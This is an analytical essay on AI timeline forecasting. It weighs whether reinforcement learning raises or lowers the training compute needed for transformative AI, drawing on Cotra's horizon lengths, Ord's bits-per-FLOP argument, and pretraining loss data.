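The long case rests instead on Cotra's view that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, an ability that evolution selected for over many generations. One way to train this ability with RL would be to have copies of the model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, and reward the total score.

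### Averaging over short and long feedback

Every realistic training run mixes horizons of different lengths. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. Cotra described three ways such a mixture might average out.

Predicting the next input might account for nearly all the training, and the resulting knowledge might carry over to longer tasks with little extra compute. In that case, H would stay short. Alternatively, some fixed fraction of the samples might have to be long. If 1 per cent of them last a year, the average is at least three and a half days, even if the rest take no time.

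An intermediate possibility is that training needs fewer samples with each tenfold increase in horizon length. Cotra modelled this with horizons from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps, giving a fraction q of the samples to the shortest horizon and the same fraction of the remainder to each longer one in turn. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so the FLOP requirement differs by a factor of about 150,000. In 2020 there was little evidence for choosing one value over the other. Cotra began by favouring a fixed fraction of long samples and ended up very uncertain.

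### A test on games and handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman, then at OpenAI, tested whether RL follows the kind of law that the formula assumes in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). A game score may not improve smoothly with compute, because a few extra points can take almost no skill at one stage and a great deal at another. They therefore measured a model's performance by the least compute that any model in the same family would need to reach its score. They trained models of many sizes on three simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

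After an early period of training, performance followed a power law in model size and amount of play in all three settings. The law implies that the best model size for a given compute budget grows as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.40 to 0.65 for Procgen, 0.66 to 0.80 for the digits and about 0.76 for Dota 2. The most careful measurement for language models is about 0.50, which is within the overall range.

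The agreement is loose, though, and the formula is sensitive to this number. An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to an α of 1 in Cotra's formula, 0.4 to an α of 1.5, and 0.8 to an α of 0.25. If two forecasters agree on how many samples a 100-billion-parameter model needs but use the two extreme values of α, their estimates for Cotra's brain-sized model differ by more than four orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on their precise values and think careful measurement might give an exponent of 0.5 everywhere.

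They are more confident that the multiplier varies between tasks. For a model of a given size, the efficient amount of training was about 2,000 times greater on Dota 2 than on the digits. Earlier work had found a factor of about 20 between pretraining on small images and pretraining on text. An estimate for RL therefore needs something like H, which can be large.

The researchers used the digit task to vary the horizon alone. The model labels a digit and immediately gets a reward of 1 or 0. They made the training algorithm credit each reward to roughly the last h guesses instead of only the latest, with h between 1 and 256. Because the digits are unrelated, crediting earlier guesses only adds noise, and the model needs more samples to average it out. The number of samples needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount for the task itself plus an amount proportional to h.

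Cotra's formula includes only the part of the sample requirement that is proportional to horizon length. In an invented example, a task needs 99 million samples plus another million for each step of the horizon. Going from one step to 100 raises the total from 100 million to 199 million, whereas the formula would predict a hundredfold increase. Hilton and colleagues conclude that their result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis, because the proportional part makes up most of the total once the horizon is long enough. They don't know whether this happens for realistic tasks.

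Their digit experiment also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard, because the model never has to explore and its guesses don't affect what comes next. Emadi (2026) proves that when feedback comes only at the end, the number of samples needed to trace an outcome to an early step can grow exponentially with the number of steps in between. Running many rollouts in parallel helps only a little. If that fully applied to training on month-long projects, even Cotra's estimate for the long case could be too low.

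All of the models in the 2023 study were also trained from scratch. Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely large model of the type they used would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 play as a person to reach the same level. They expect a smaller gap for models with useful pretraining, which every language model now trained with RL has had.

### A separate horizon for each phase

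*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of work done at Epoch AI, proposes a way to fit pretraining and RL into the same formula. Each phase of training gets its own horizon, and the forecaster adds up the compute:

Training FLOP = F × (H₁ × S₁ + H₂ × S₂ + …)

Here S is the number of samples in each phase. The horizon is one token in pretraining and longer in RL, perhaps the length of a whole rollout. The proposal's author had not tested it and doubted that anyone could measure horizons well enough for precise forecasts.

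Splitting the calculation into two phases lowers the estimate only if pretraining greatly reduces S₂, the number of samples needed in the second phase. If a brain-sized model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples in each phase, a second phase with a horizon of 1,000 seconds takes a thousand times as much compute as a first phase with a horizon of one second, so the split doesn't lower the estimate. According to the article, pretraining will probably make S₂ much smaller, because a developer can do most of the training on short tasks and use long ones sparingly.

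### What DeepSeek-R1 implies

As a rough check, DeepSeek's chip-hours imply between 85 and 340 billion tokens of rollouts for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero together. That is about 9 to 34 million rollouts if they averaged 10,000 tokens, as they did for Phi-4-reasoning, or 43 to 170 million if they averaged 2,000.

R1 has 37 billion active parameters. For a model of that size, Cotra's constants give 480 billion samples, between 3,000 and 60,000 times the number of rollouts in R1's training. At 10,000 tokens each, 480 billion rollouts would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 400 times the compute of the pretraining run. DeepSeek probably used less than 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning. Counting all of R1's parameters rather than only the active ones would make the mismatch larger.

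The same formula's prediction was thousands of times too high for reinforcement learning but only somewhat too low for pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens. That is 28 times the predicted number of samples if a sample is one token, or about six times if a sample is a subjective second of reading.

This isn't quite a fair test. The formula describes training a model from scratch until more data would be a poor use of compute, whereas DeepSeek stopped when it had a good product, and further training might have improved the model. R1's reinforcement learning also used mainly problems with checkable answers, in areas that V3's training data already covered heavily. A person could read a 10,000-token rollout in about half an hour, so R1 offers no evidence on tasks that take weeks. But these differences would have to account for a factor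 of thousands for RL to need as many samples as pretraining.

R1 fits the first of Cotra's three mixtures, in which prediction dominates. The average horizon is the total experience divided by the number of samples. Rollouts add to the experience but add almost nothing to the number of samples. R1's rollouts lengthened the average from one token to about 1.03 at most. If a developer generated as many tokens in RL as it used in pretraining, the average would only double. To lengthen it from one second to 8.8 hours, the middle of the medium case, RL would have to supply more than 99.99 per cent of all tokens.

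The 2020 estimate therefore included training of the kind DeepSeek used, but it gave the short case a weight of only 20 per cent, against 45 per cent for the medium and long cases combined. A forecaster who defends the estimate because it allowed for RL should now move some weight from the medium and long cases to the short case, which lowers the FLOP requirement. Cotra partly expected this. She lists several ways to shorten horizons, such as human feedback on intermediate steps, and judges them more likely to work by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She adds that a better model would make short horizons more probable over time, but the published model keeps the probabilities fixed.

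How much weight to shift between horizon lengths depends on whether a transformative model must learn new skills over months, and maths rollouts are poor evidence on that. The author's reply to a reader of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* recommended keeping a broad range of horizons but leaning towards the shorter ones.

A range this broad also makes the view hard to refute. A distribution that covers some twenty orders of magnitude is compatible with almost any result about RL, so its compatibility with a result does not show that it predicted that result. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the report, however, praised the framework for assuming almost nothing, since anyone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can shift the probability towards higher requirements.

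### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

When effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6, a forecast is too low by a factor of about 230 after five years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap. The rest comes from physical compute, including longer training runs, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that both Cotra and Davidson ignored. The gap is weak evidence about the FLOP requirement, since Crox's rerun of Davidson's model brought the date forward by about 13 years without lowering the requirement.

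The retrospective also argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one gives almost the same date. It similarly treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a real change, but probably too small to show up on a scale of orders of magnitude. It offers no calculation to support this judgement about RL's effect.

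One of its arguments about the requirement depends on confusing two kinds of horizon. It rules out the short-horizon case because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, citing METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. But METR's "time horizon" describes what a finished model can do, measured as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50 per cent success rate (METR, 2026). Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs per training signal. A model that learned mostly from single tokens may well complete a four-hour programming task, which would be evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer work.

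No one has yet trained a model with enough compute to test the short case. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, and the short case has a median of 10³¹ in 2020 FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it would reach the short, medium and long medians in about two, five and a half, and nine years. If it grows by a factor of 3.6, it would take about four, ten and 16 years. Using the medium anchor in place of all the anchors may barely change the forecast, but using the short anchor in place of the medium one brings the date forward by more than three years even at the faster rate.

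## The view that reinforcement learning raises the compute requirement

DeepSeek-R1 trained on fairly short rollouts with checkable answers, and that kind of RL took little compute. In three essays from September and October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that this won't last as tasks get longer and developers scale RL up. Ord gives no FLOP requirement for transformative AI, but if his figures are right and RL has to supply the gains that pretraining used to supply, any such requirement rises by several orders of magnitude.

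### Bits per FLOP

Ord's first essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), compares how much information a model can get from each kind of training. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. A token to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the "24" in the textbook, which the model gave a 10 per cent probability, carries 3.3 bits.

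An untrained model has to pick the next token from 50,000 to 100,000 candidates, which takes about 16 bits. Once it has learned how common each token is, this drops to about 11 bits. Later it learns to predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters (about 3 × 10¹³ bits) by the number of tokens in its training text (about 10¹³) and again gets about 3 bits per token. The match is reassuring but weak evidence, because parameter storage measures the model's capacity rather than how much it learned.

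A pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit per rollout. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord uses 10,000 as a round number, which gives at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For longer tasks, he uses METR's tests of o3, which allowed the model about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. He guesses that the model typically wrote about 1 million tokens per attempt, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token.

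Dividing bits per token by FLOP per token gives bits per FLOP. A model with N parameters uses 6N FLOP per token in pretraining and about 8N in reinforcement learning.

| Training | Bits per token | Bits per FLOP | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 | 0.5/N | – |
| RL, 10,000-token rollouts | 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵/N | 40,000 times |
| RL, 1-million-token rollouts | 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷/N | 4 million times |

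The gap is even wider when measured in chip-hours. If pretraining runs at 25 per cent of a chip's peak and RL at 10 per cent, pretraining's advantages become factors of 100,000 and 10 million. Ord's headline range is 1,000 to 1 million.

Longer tasks further reduce the information gained per FLOP, because a rollout ten times as long takes ten times as much compute and still ends in a single pass or fail. When Ord wrote, the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests was doubling every seven months. If rollouts lengthen at the same rate, the information per FLOP halves every seven months. Cotra raised much the same concern through the concept of effective horizon length.

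Ord gives several caveats. A rollout graded only pass or fail can teach a model at most one bit, and a model may learn less than the maximum in either pretraining or reinforcement learning. Graders can also give partial credit, which can convey more than one bit. Much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is worth very little.

Ord guesses that RL has worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's RL agents beat people at Atari games and at Go, but training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder to teach it another, and the Go agent couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covers every subject people write about, including thousands that no developer had in mind. Ord therefore expects newer models to improve less on tasks outside their RL training. If so, a developer might have to run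 RL separately for each of the many kinds of work a transformative system would do.

### Why the success rate matters

A rollout gives a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. Ord mentions this in a footnote. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI (and not the Patel of Patel and AJ), made it the basis of a separate argument. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per rollout is

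H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information per attempt at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 at 10 per cent, 0.08 at 1 per cent and 0.01 at 0.1 per cent. Showing the model the right answer, as pretraining does, gives −log₂ p bits, where p is the success rate, which is 6.6 bits at 1 per cent and 10 at 0.1 per cent. So the model learns most from a worked answer, and least from trial and error, on problems it can hardly ever solve. This inefficiency adds to the compute needed for long rollouts.

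Above a 50 per cent success rate, the comparison reverses and RL gives more information per answer. Patel thinks this helps little. If success rates follow a power law, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes as much compute as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, so most of the training happens at success rates where RL gives almost no information. His extreme example is an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is". With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95 per cent chance of producing "blue" at least once.

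Rare successes also make training erratic. Most batches of rollouts contain no successes, and then one chance success produces a large adjustment. For both reasons, developers need a base model that already succeeds some of the time and a supply of problems that get harder as the model improves. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves meet both needs automatically, because an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50 per cent.

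The formula is symmetrical, so a rollout also gives little information when the success rate is close to 100 per cent. At 99 per cent, a rollout again gives only 0.08 bits, which is one bit for every 12 million tokens if each rollout is a million tokens long. Ord points out that many practical uses need a success rate above 99 per cent.

### Better reasoning or more of it

Ord's other two essays use benchmark scores rather than theory. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* examines how much of a reasoning model's improvement remains if it can write no more than its predecessor. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point.

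Sonnet 3.7's scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it generates. Ord extends this line back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap at that point between the line and the older model's score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from reasoning at greater length, up to 30 times as long in one case.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
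|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

In an earlier analysis, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to RL itself. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. Even then, Sonnet 3.7's output was about twice as long as the older model's, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

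RL contributed more than the table might suggest, because it taught Sonnet 3.7 to make use of such long reasoning. The older model wouldn't have gained 28 points from being told to write 30 times as much. The table separates the improvement users get at no extra cost from the improvement they pay for with every question. It also covers only one pair of models, and Ord acknowledges that outsiders lack the data to repeat the comparison between successive generations of reasoning models.

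### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates the gain from additional RL by measuring slopes on charts that OpenAI published with o1. One chart plots the model's AIME score against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. OpenAI removed the numbers from these axes, but the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), reproduces a later copy with relative values that confirm the range.

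A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points per factor of ten. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raises it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points per factor of ten. At that rate, RL compute must grow by about 3.6 orders of magnitude to raise the score from 20 to 80 per cent. Ord rounds this to four, so his rule is that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. More generally, the required increase in RL compute is the square of the required increase in inference compute.

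In OpenAI's launch chart for o3, the score on another version of the AIME rises from about 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, or 15.5 points per factor of ten, which agrees well with the o1 chart. Ord also finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts for a model with a tenth of the RL compute. He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL compute it used for that model, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the same pattern he is checking.

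### The million-fold estimate

The charts don't cover pretraining, so Ord takes the conversion between inference and training compute from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI. Both estimated that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. Squaring 1,000 gives the RL equivalent, so a million times more RL compute would match 100 times more pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

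In orders of magnitude, the estimate makes RL three times as demanding as pretraining:

RL scale-up ≈ (pretraining scale-up)³

Developers could ignore RL's compute requirements while RL was a tiny share of training. In Ord's example, a model's total training compute is 1.01 times its pretraining compute. Using ten times as much RL compute raises the total to only 1.1 times pretraining compute, which is worthwhile if it saves users from paying for three times as many tokens. Ord estimates that by late 2025 RL compute had grown about a million-fold, while total training compute had at most doubled.

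Scaling RL adds little to total training compute only until RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model had reached that point. From there, using ten times more RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and using a million times more multiplies it by about 500,000. Ord rounds the latter figure up to a million. He calculates that using a million times Grok 4's training compute would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips it trained on with five datacentres of 200,000 chips each, and then using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

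Relying on RL rather than pretraining for further gains can delay the forecast arrival of transformative AI by several years. Suppose a model has used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and the same amount on RL, and that reaching transformative AI requires the capability gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Achieving that gain through RL alone would take 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, 10,000 times the 5 × 10²⁷ needed through pretraining. The larger requirement delays the forecast date by about four years if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and by about seven years if it grows by a factor of 3.6.

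Ord argues in general terms that compute has driven much of AI progress, so if developers can no longer turn more of it into better models at a reasonable price, progress will slow and timelines will lengthen. His November version is slightly more cautious than his October one. In October he expected one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL, and thought developers might already have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence. In November he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase, and wrote that developers may be losing that ability.

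### A shifted curve or a flatter one

A constant shortage of information can't explain the flatter slope that the charts suggest for RL, so one half of Ord's case doesn't quite explain the other. If RL needed 40,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie 4.6 orders of magnitude to the right but have the same slope. The first gains would take far more compute, but the next hundredfold increase would improve performance as much as it does in pretraining.

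Ord accepted this when a reader raised it. For the slope to flatten, the information per FLOP has to fall as training proceeds. The reader suggested that one reason could be that rollouts get longer, and Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, rollouts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

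Halving the slope means that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as pretraining for the same improvement, whereas Ord estimates three times as many. The reader who raised the objection guessed that the multiple is between 1.5 and 2, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. In the example above, a multiple of two adds two orders of magnitude to the requirement, compared with four under Ord's estimate.

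The slope may also improve as the supply of tasks grows. While RL was cheap, developers found it easier to add compute than to write new tasks, so they trained models more on a limited set, and the gains carried over less well to the benchmark. As compute bills rise, money is better spent on new tasks than on more compute. Developers can also limit rollout length, although that doesn't help with tasks that require a million tokens.

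### What a bit is worth

Bits clearly aren't all equally useful, but counting them treats them as if they were. R1 and R1-Zero together trained on perhaps 9 to 34 million rollouts, or at most about 4 megabytes of information at one bit per rollout. V3's pretraining offered about 5.5 terabytes, at 3 bits for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. RL supplied at most around a millionth of the total, yet it turned an ordinary chat model into one of the best reasoning models of early 2025.

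*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), whose author had at first agreed with Ord, argues that most tokens in a solution have no bearing on whether it succeeds. Learning to predict them moves the parameters in directions irrelevant to the task, and the useful signal gets lost. A pass or fail carries very little information, but all of it concerns success. A success that comes once in a hundred tries carries 6.6 bits, twice as much as a typical token of text, and gives the model an example of a solution that works.

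The essay has some evidence that RL can work well despite its sparse signal. RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. Developers can also train a model on its own successful rollouts by next-token prediction, which gives a signal at every token. If signal density were what mattered, this should easily beat RL, but in practice it does worse.

But in the same essay, which he calls speculative, Dwarkesh Patel accepts a good part of the case against RL. He argues that RL works only when a strong base model is already close to the desired behaviour, because a small number of bits can move the parameters only a short way, so no one could teach a model English like this. Developers increasingly add a stage called mid-training, next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks, to bring the model close enough to the desired behaviour before RL begins.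 Patel also grants that RL's bits are more valuable than those from pretraining, since web text rarely records how someone noticed and fixed a mistake, but he replies that they are available only over a narrow range of success rates.

The ratios of 40,000 and 4 million are therefore poor estimates of how much compute RL needs. They are better evidence that RL can't replace pretraining for abilities far beyond the base model's.

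### How much weight the charts can bear

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL improves performance largely through longer reasoning but doubts his 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimated the slopes from a few data points, and outsiders can't see the training details that might change the slopes. The direct measurements also come from one developer and one kind of test, competition mathematics. Ord replies that other companies' models were about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can have been scaling RL much better. This inference is fairly weak because companies with similar scores may have used very different amounts of RL compute.

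The million-fold figure is less certain, because it multiplies the uncertain slope by an estimate of how much inference compute can replace training compute, and that estimate predates reasoning models. If 100 times more inference were enough to match 100 times more training, the equivalent increase in RL compute would fall from a million-fold to 10,000-fold.

The exchange rates also don't hold everywhere. Taken literally, they imply that xAI could have skipped most of Grok 4's RL and given the base model 100 times as much inference compute, which almost no one thinks would have worked. Epoch AI notes that RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Ord replies to this kind of objection that RL matters mostly because it makes longer reasoning useful, so users still have to pay for the extra tokens. That is a reasonable point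 about cost, but it doesn't measure the value of RL at the limit of a model's ability.

Better methods could make performance rise faster with RL compute. Epoch AI cites a study of RL scaling, at far smaller scale than o1, in which a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If that held for the largest models, RL would scale about as well as inference, and Ord's million-fold increase in compute would become 1,000-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was a small part of the total cost, so o1 and o3 may not show how efficient RL can be.

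Denser rewards could also increase the information a model gets per token. If a grader marked a million-token rollout pass or fail every 10,000 tokens, the rollout could give up to 100 bits, as much per token as short rollouts give. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from finer scoring. DeepSeek tried scoring intermediate steps for R1 and found it hard to do reliably. So far, there is better evidence for gains from algorithms than from denser rewards.

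Epoch AI also disputes that expensive inference will hold back progress for long. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost despite a higher price per token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use.

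### The premise that pretraining had stalled

A shallow RL slope raises the FLOP requirement only if developers must rely on RL. If they can still scale up pretraining, a developer who wants the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute can buy that much compute. Ord's conclusion about timelines therefore depends on his claim that pretraining had stalled. In 2025 he had some grounds for that claim. He pointed to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and which OpenAI soon retired.

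More recent evidence counts against this claim. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki (2026) made the losses public in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka (2026) concludes that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Lower loss can come from better data and algorithms as well as more compute, so Ord may still have been right that developers had slowed the growth of pretraining compute, but he was wrong if he inferred that pretraining could bring little further improvement.

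Overall progress hasn't slowed either. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the month of Ord's scaling essay, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 12 points in eight months, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index can't separate the effects of pretraining, RL and longer reasoning, and Ord had allowed for another jump or two. But if McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, many of the year's improvements needed far less compute than the scale-ups in Ord's calculation.

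Better pretraining also makes RL more productive. By Dwarkesh Patel's formula, a base model that solves 10 per cent of a set of problems gets almost six times as much information from each rollout as one that solves 1 per cent. Ord's argument still mostly holds for abilities that a model can hardly learn from text, such as running a project for a month. Such tasks also have the longest rollouts, and a developer can't avoid the compute they require by pretraining on more text.

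## The view that reinforcement learning lowers the compute requirement

The case for a lower requirement starts from the gains that developers had already made with RL by early 2025, which took very little compute. If a developer could have matched those gains only with a much larger pretraining run, a FLOP requirement based on pretraining alone is too high. Ord's argument is instead about how much compute the next gains from RL will take.

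For a long time, outsiders couldn't check this because developers kept their pretraining losses secret. Then Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's losses on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December.

Each company tests its models on its own code. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has used internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A speaker at an OpenAI talk explained that the company knows this code isn't public, so a model can't do well on it from memory, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Because the two companies' code differs, only changes in loss within one company are meaningful, and Anthropic's losses of around 0.25 can't be compared with OpenAI's of around 0.8.

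### Models with the same loss

Kaplan set the losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. 机器之心 gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

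Before RL, o1 and o3 predicted text about as well as GPT-4o. After RL, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index and o3 scored 22 points higher, which is about a year and a half of progress at the index's recent pace. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than any of them but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The three Claude models show a smaller version of the same pattern, with a gain of 10.5 points at constant loss.

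This is a problem for any forecast that uses a target loss, such as Barnett and Besiroglu's. By that measure, GPT-4o and o3 are equally far from transformative AI, and GPT-4.5 is closer than o3.

The losses probably match because the models share a base. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, though its account of which model came from which is a best guess because OpenAI keeps this secret. It also describes reasoning training as some combination of RL on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data. The 22 points therefore measure the combined effect of everything OpenAI did after pretraining. RL presumably contributed the most, but nobody outside the company can separate its effect from the rest.

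### What the gain would have cost in pretraining

GPT-4.5 gives a rough price for the alternative, since OpenAI got its 10 points mainly by pretraining a larger model. Suppose that GPT-4.5 took R times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, and that index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A gain of g points then costs a factor of

R^(g/10)

If R is 10, o3's 22 points correspond to 10^2.2, or about 160, times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This illustrative figure depends heavily on R.

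OpenAI hasn't published R. In the talk, a speaker said that the company had treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in compute, which makes a half step about tenfold. But that increase is relative to GPT-4, so R also depends on how much compute GPT-4o took. If GPT-4o took half as much as GPT-4, R is 20. If it took three times as much, R is a little over 3, in line with some outside guesses. A range of 3 to 10 seems the most defensible.

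The last two columns of the table show how much earlier a forecast date would be if the requirement fell by o3's full factor, at each of the two growth rates of effective compute used so far.

| R | Worth of o1's 15.5 points | Worth of o3's 22 points | Years earlier, at 10.7-fold growth | Years earlier, at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 times | 11 times | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 12 times | 34 times | 1.5 | 2.8 |
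| 10 | 35 times | 160 times | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 100 times | 730 times | 2.8 | 5.1 |

Estimating from the losses gives an even lower figure. GPT-4.5's loss is 3.1 per cent below GPT-4o's. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which ten times the compute cuts loss by 11 per cent, that reduction would take only 1.9 times the compute, and o3's gain would be equivalent to about four times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Both estimates are probably too low, because the 2020 law came from ordinary text and has no term for irreducible loss. If part of the loss on OpenAI's code is irreducible, the part that training can still remove fell by more than 3.1 per cent.

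Even on the low figures, RL appears to take much less compute than scaling up pretraining. If o1 used about as much RL compute as DeepSeek-R1, o3's RL used at most about 10²⁴ FLOP. For scale, suppose GPT-4o's pretraining took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An elevenfold increase would then have required 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times o3's RL compute, and a 160-fold increase would have required nearly 5,000 times o3's RL compute.

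These numbers are more consistent with Ord's view than they seem. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1 and gained 6.5 points. If R is 10, a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 10 points, so RL needs about 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining for the same gain. If R is 3, RL needs 3.2 times as many, close to the factor of three that Ord estimated from other data. In either case, RL's first gains took little compute because it started from such a small amount. A forecaster can accept this and still expect the next 22 points to require a lot of compute.

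The 10.7-fold growth rate already includes algorithmic progress up to 2025, so a forecaster who uses it and also lowers the compute requirement would count some of that progress twice.

### How much of the gap belongs to training

The largest problem with the conversion is inference compute. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, o3 reasons at length before it answers. Ord attributed between 63 and 92 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement on three benchmarks to longer reasoning. If those shares held for o3's 22-point gain on the index, training would account for only 2 to 8 points with reasoning length held equal. At an R of 10, that is equivalent to training with between 1.5 and 6.5 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

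Whether to make this deduction depends on how the forecast assumes the system will be used. The FLOP requirement covers only training, so if a transformative system can reason for any length of time, the full 22 points count, even though the longer reasoning uses extra compute each time someone runs the model. If the system has to be cheap enough to run in millions of copies, the smaller figure is more relevant.

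The index may also favour the skills that RL trains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived. Those three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers have concentrated their RL. The fourth, based on the unusual machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent RL hasn't focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. Still, an index with more writing and general knowledge might put GPT-4.5 much closer to o3.

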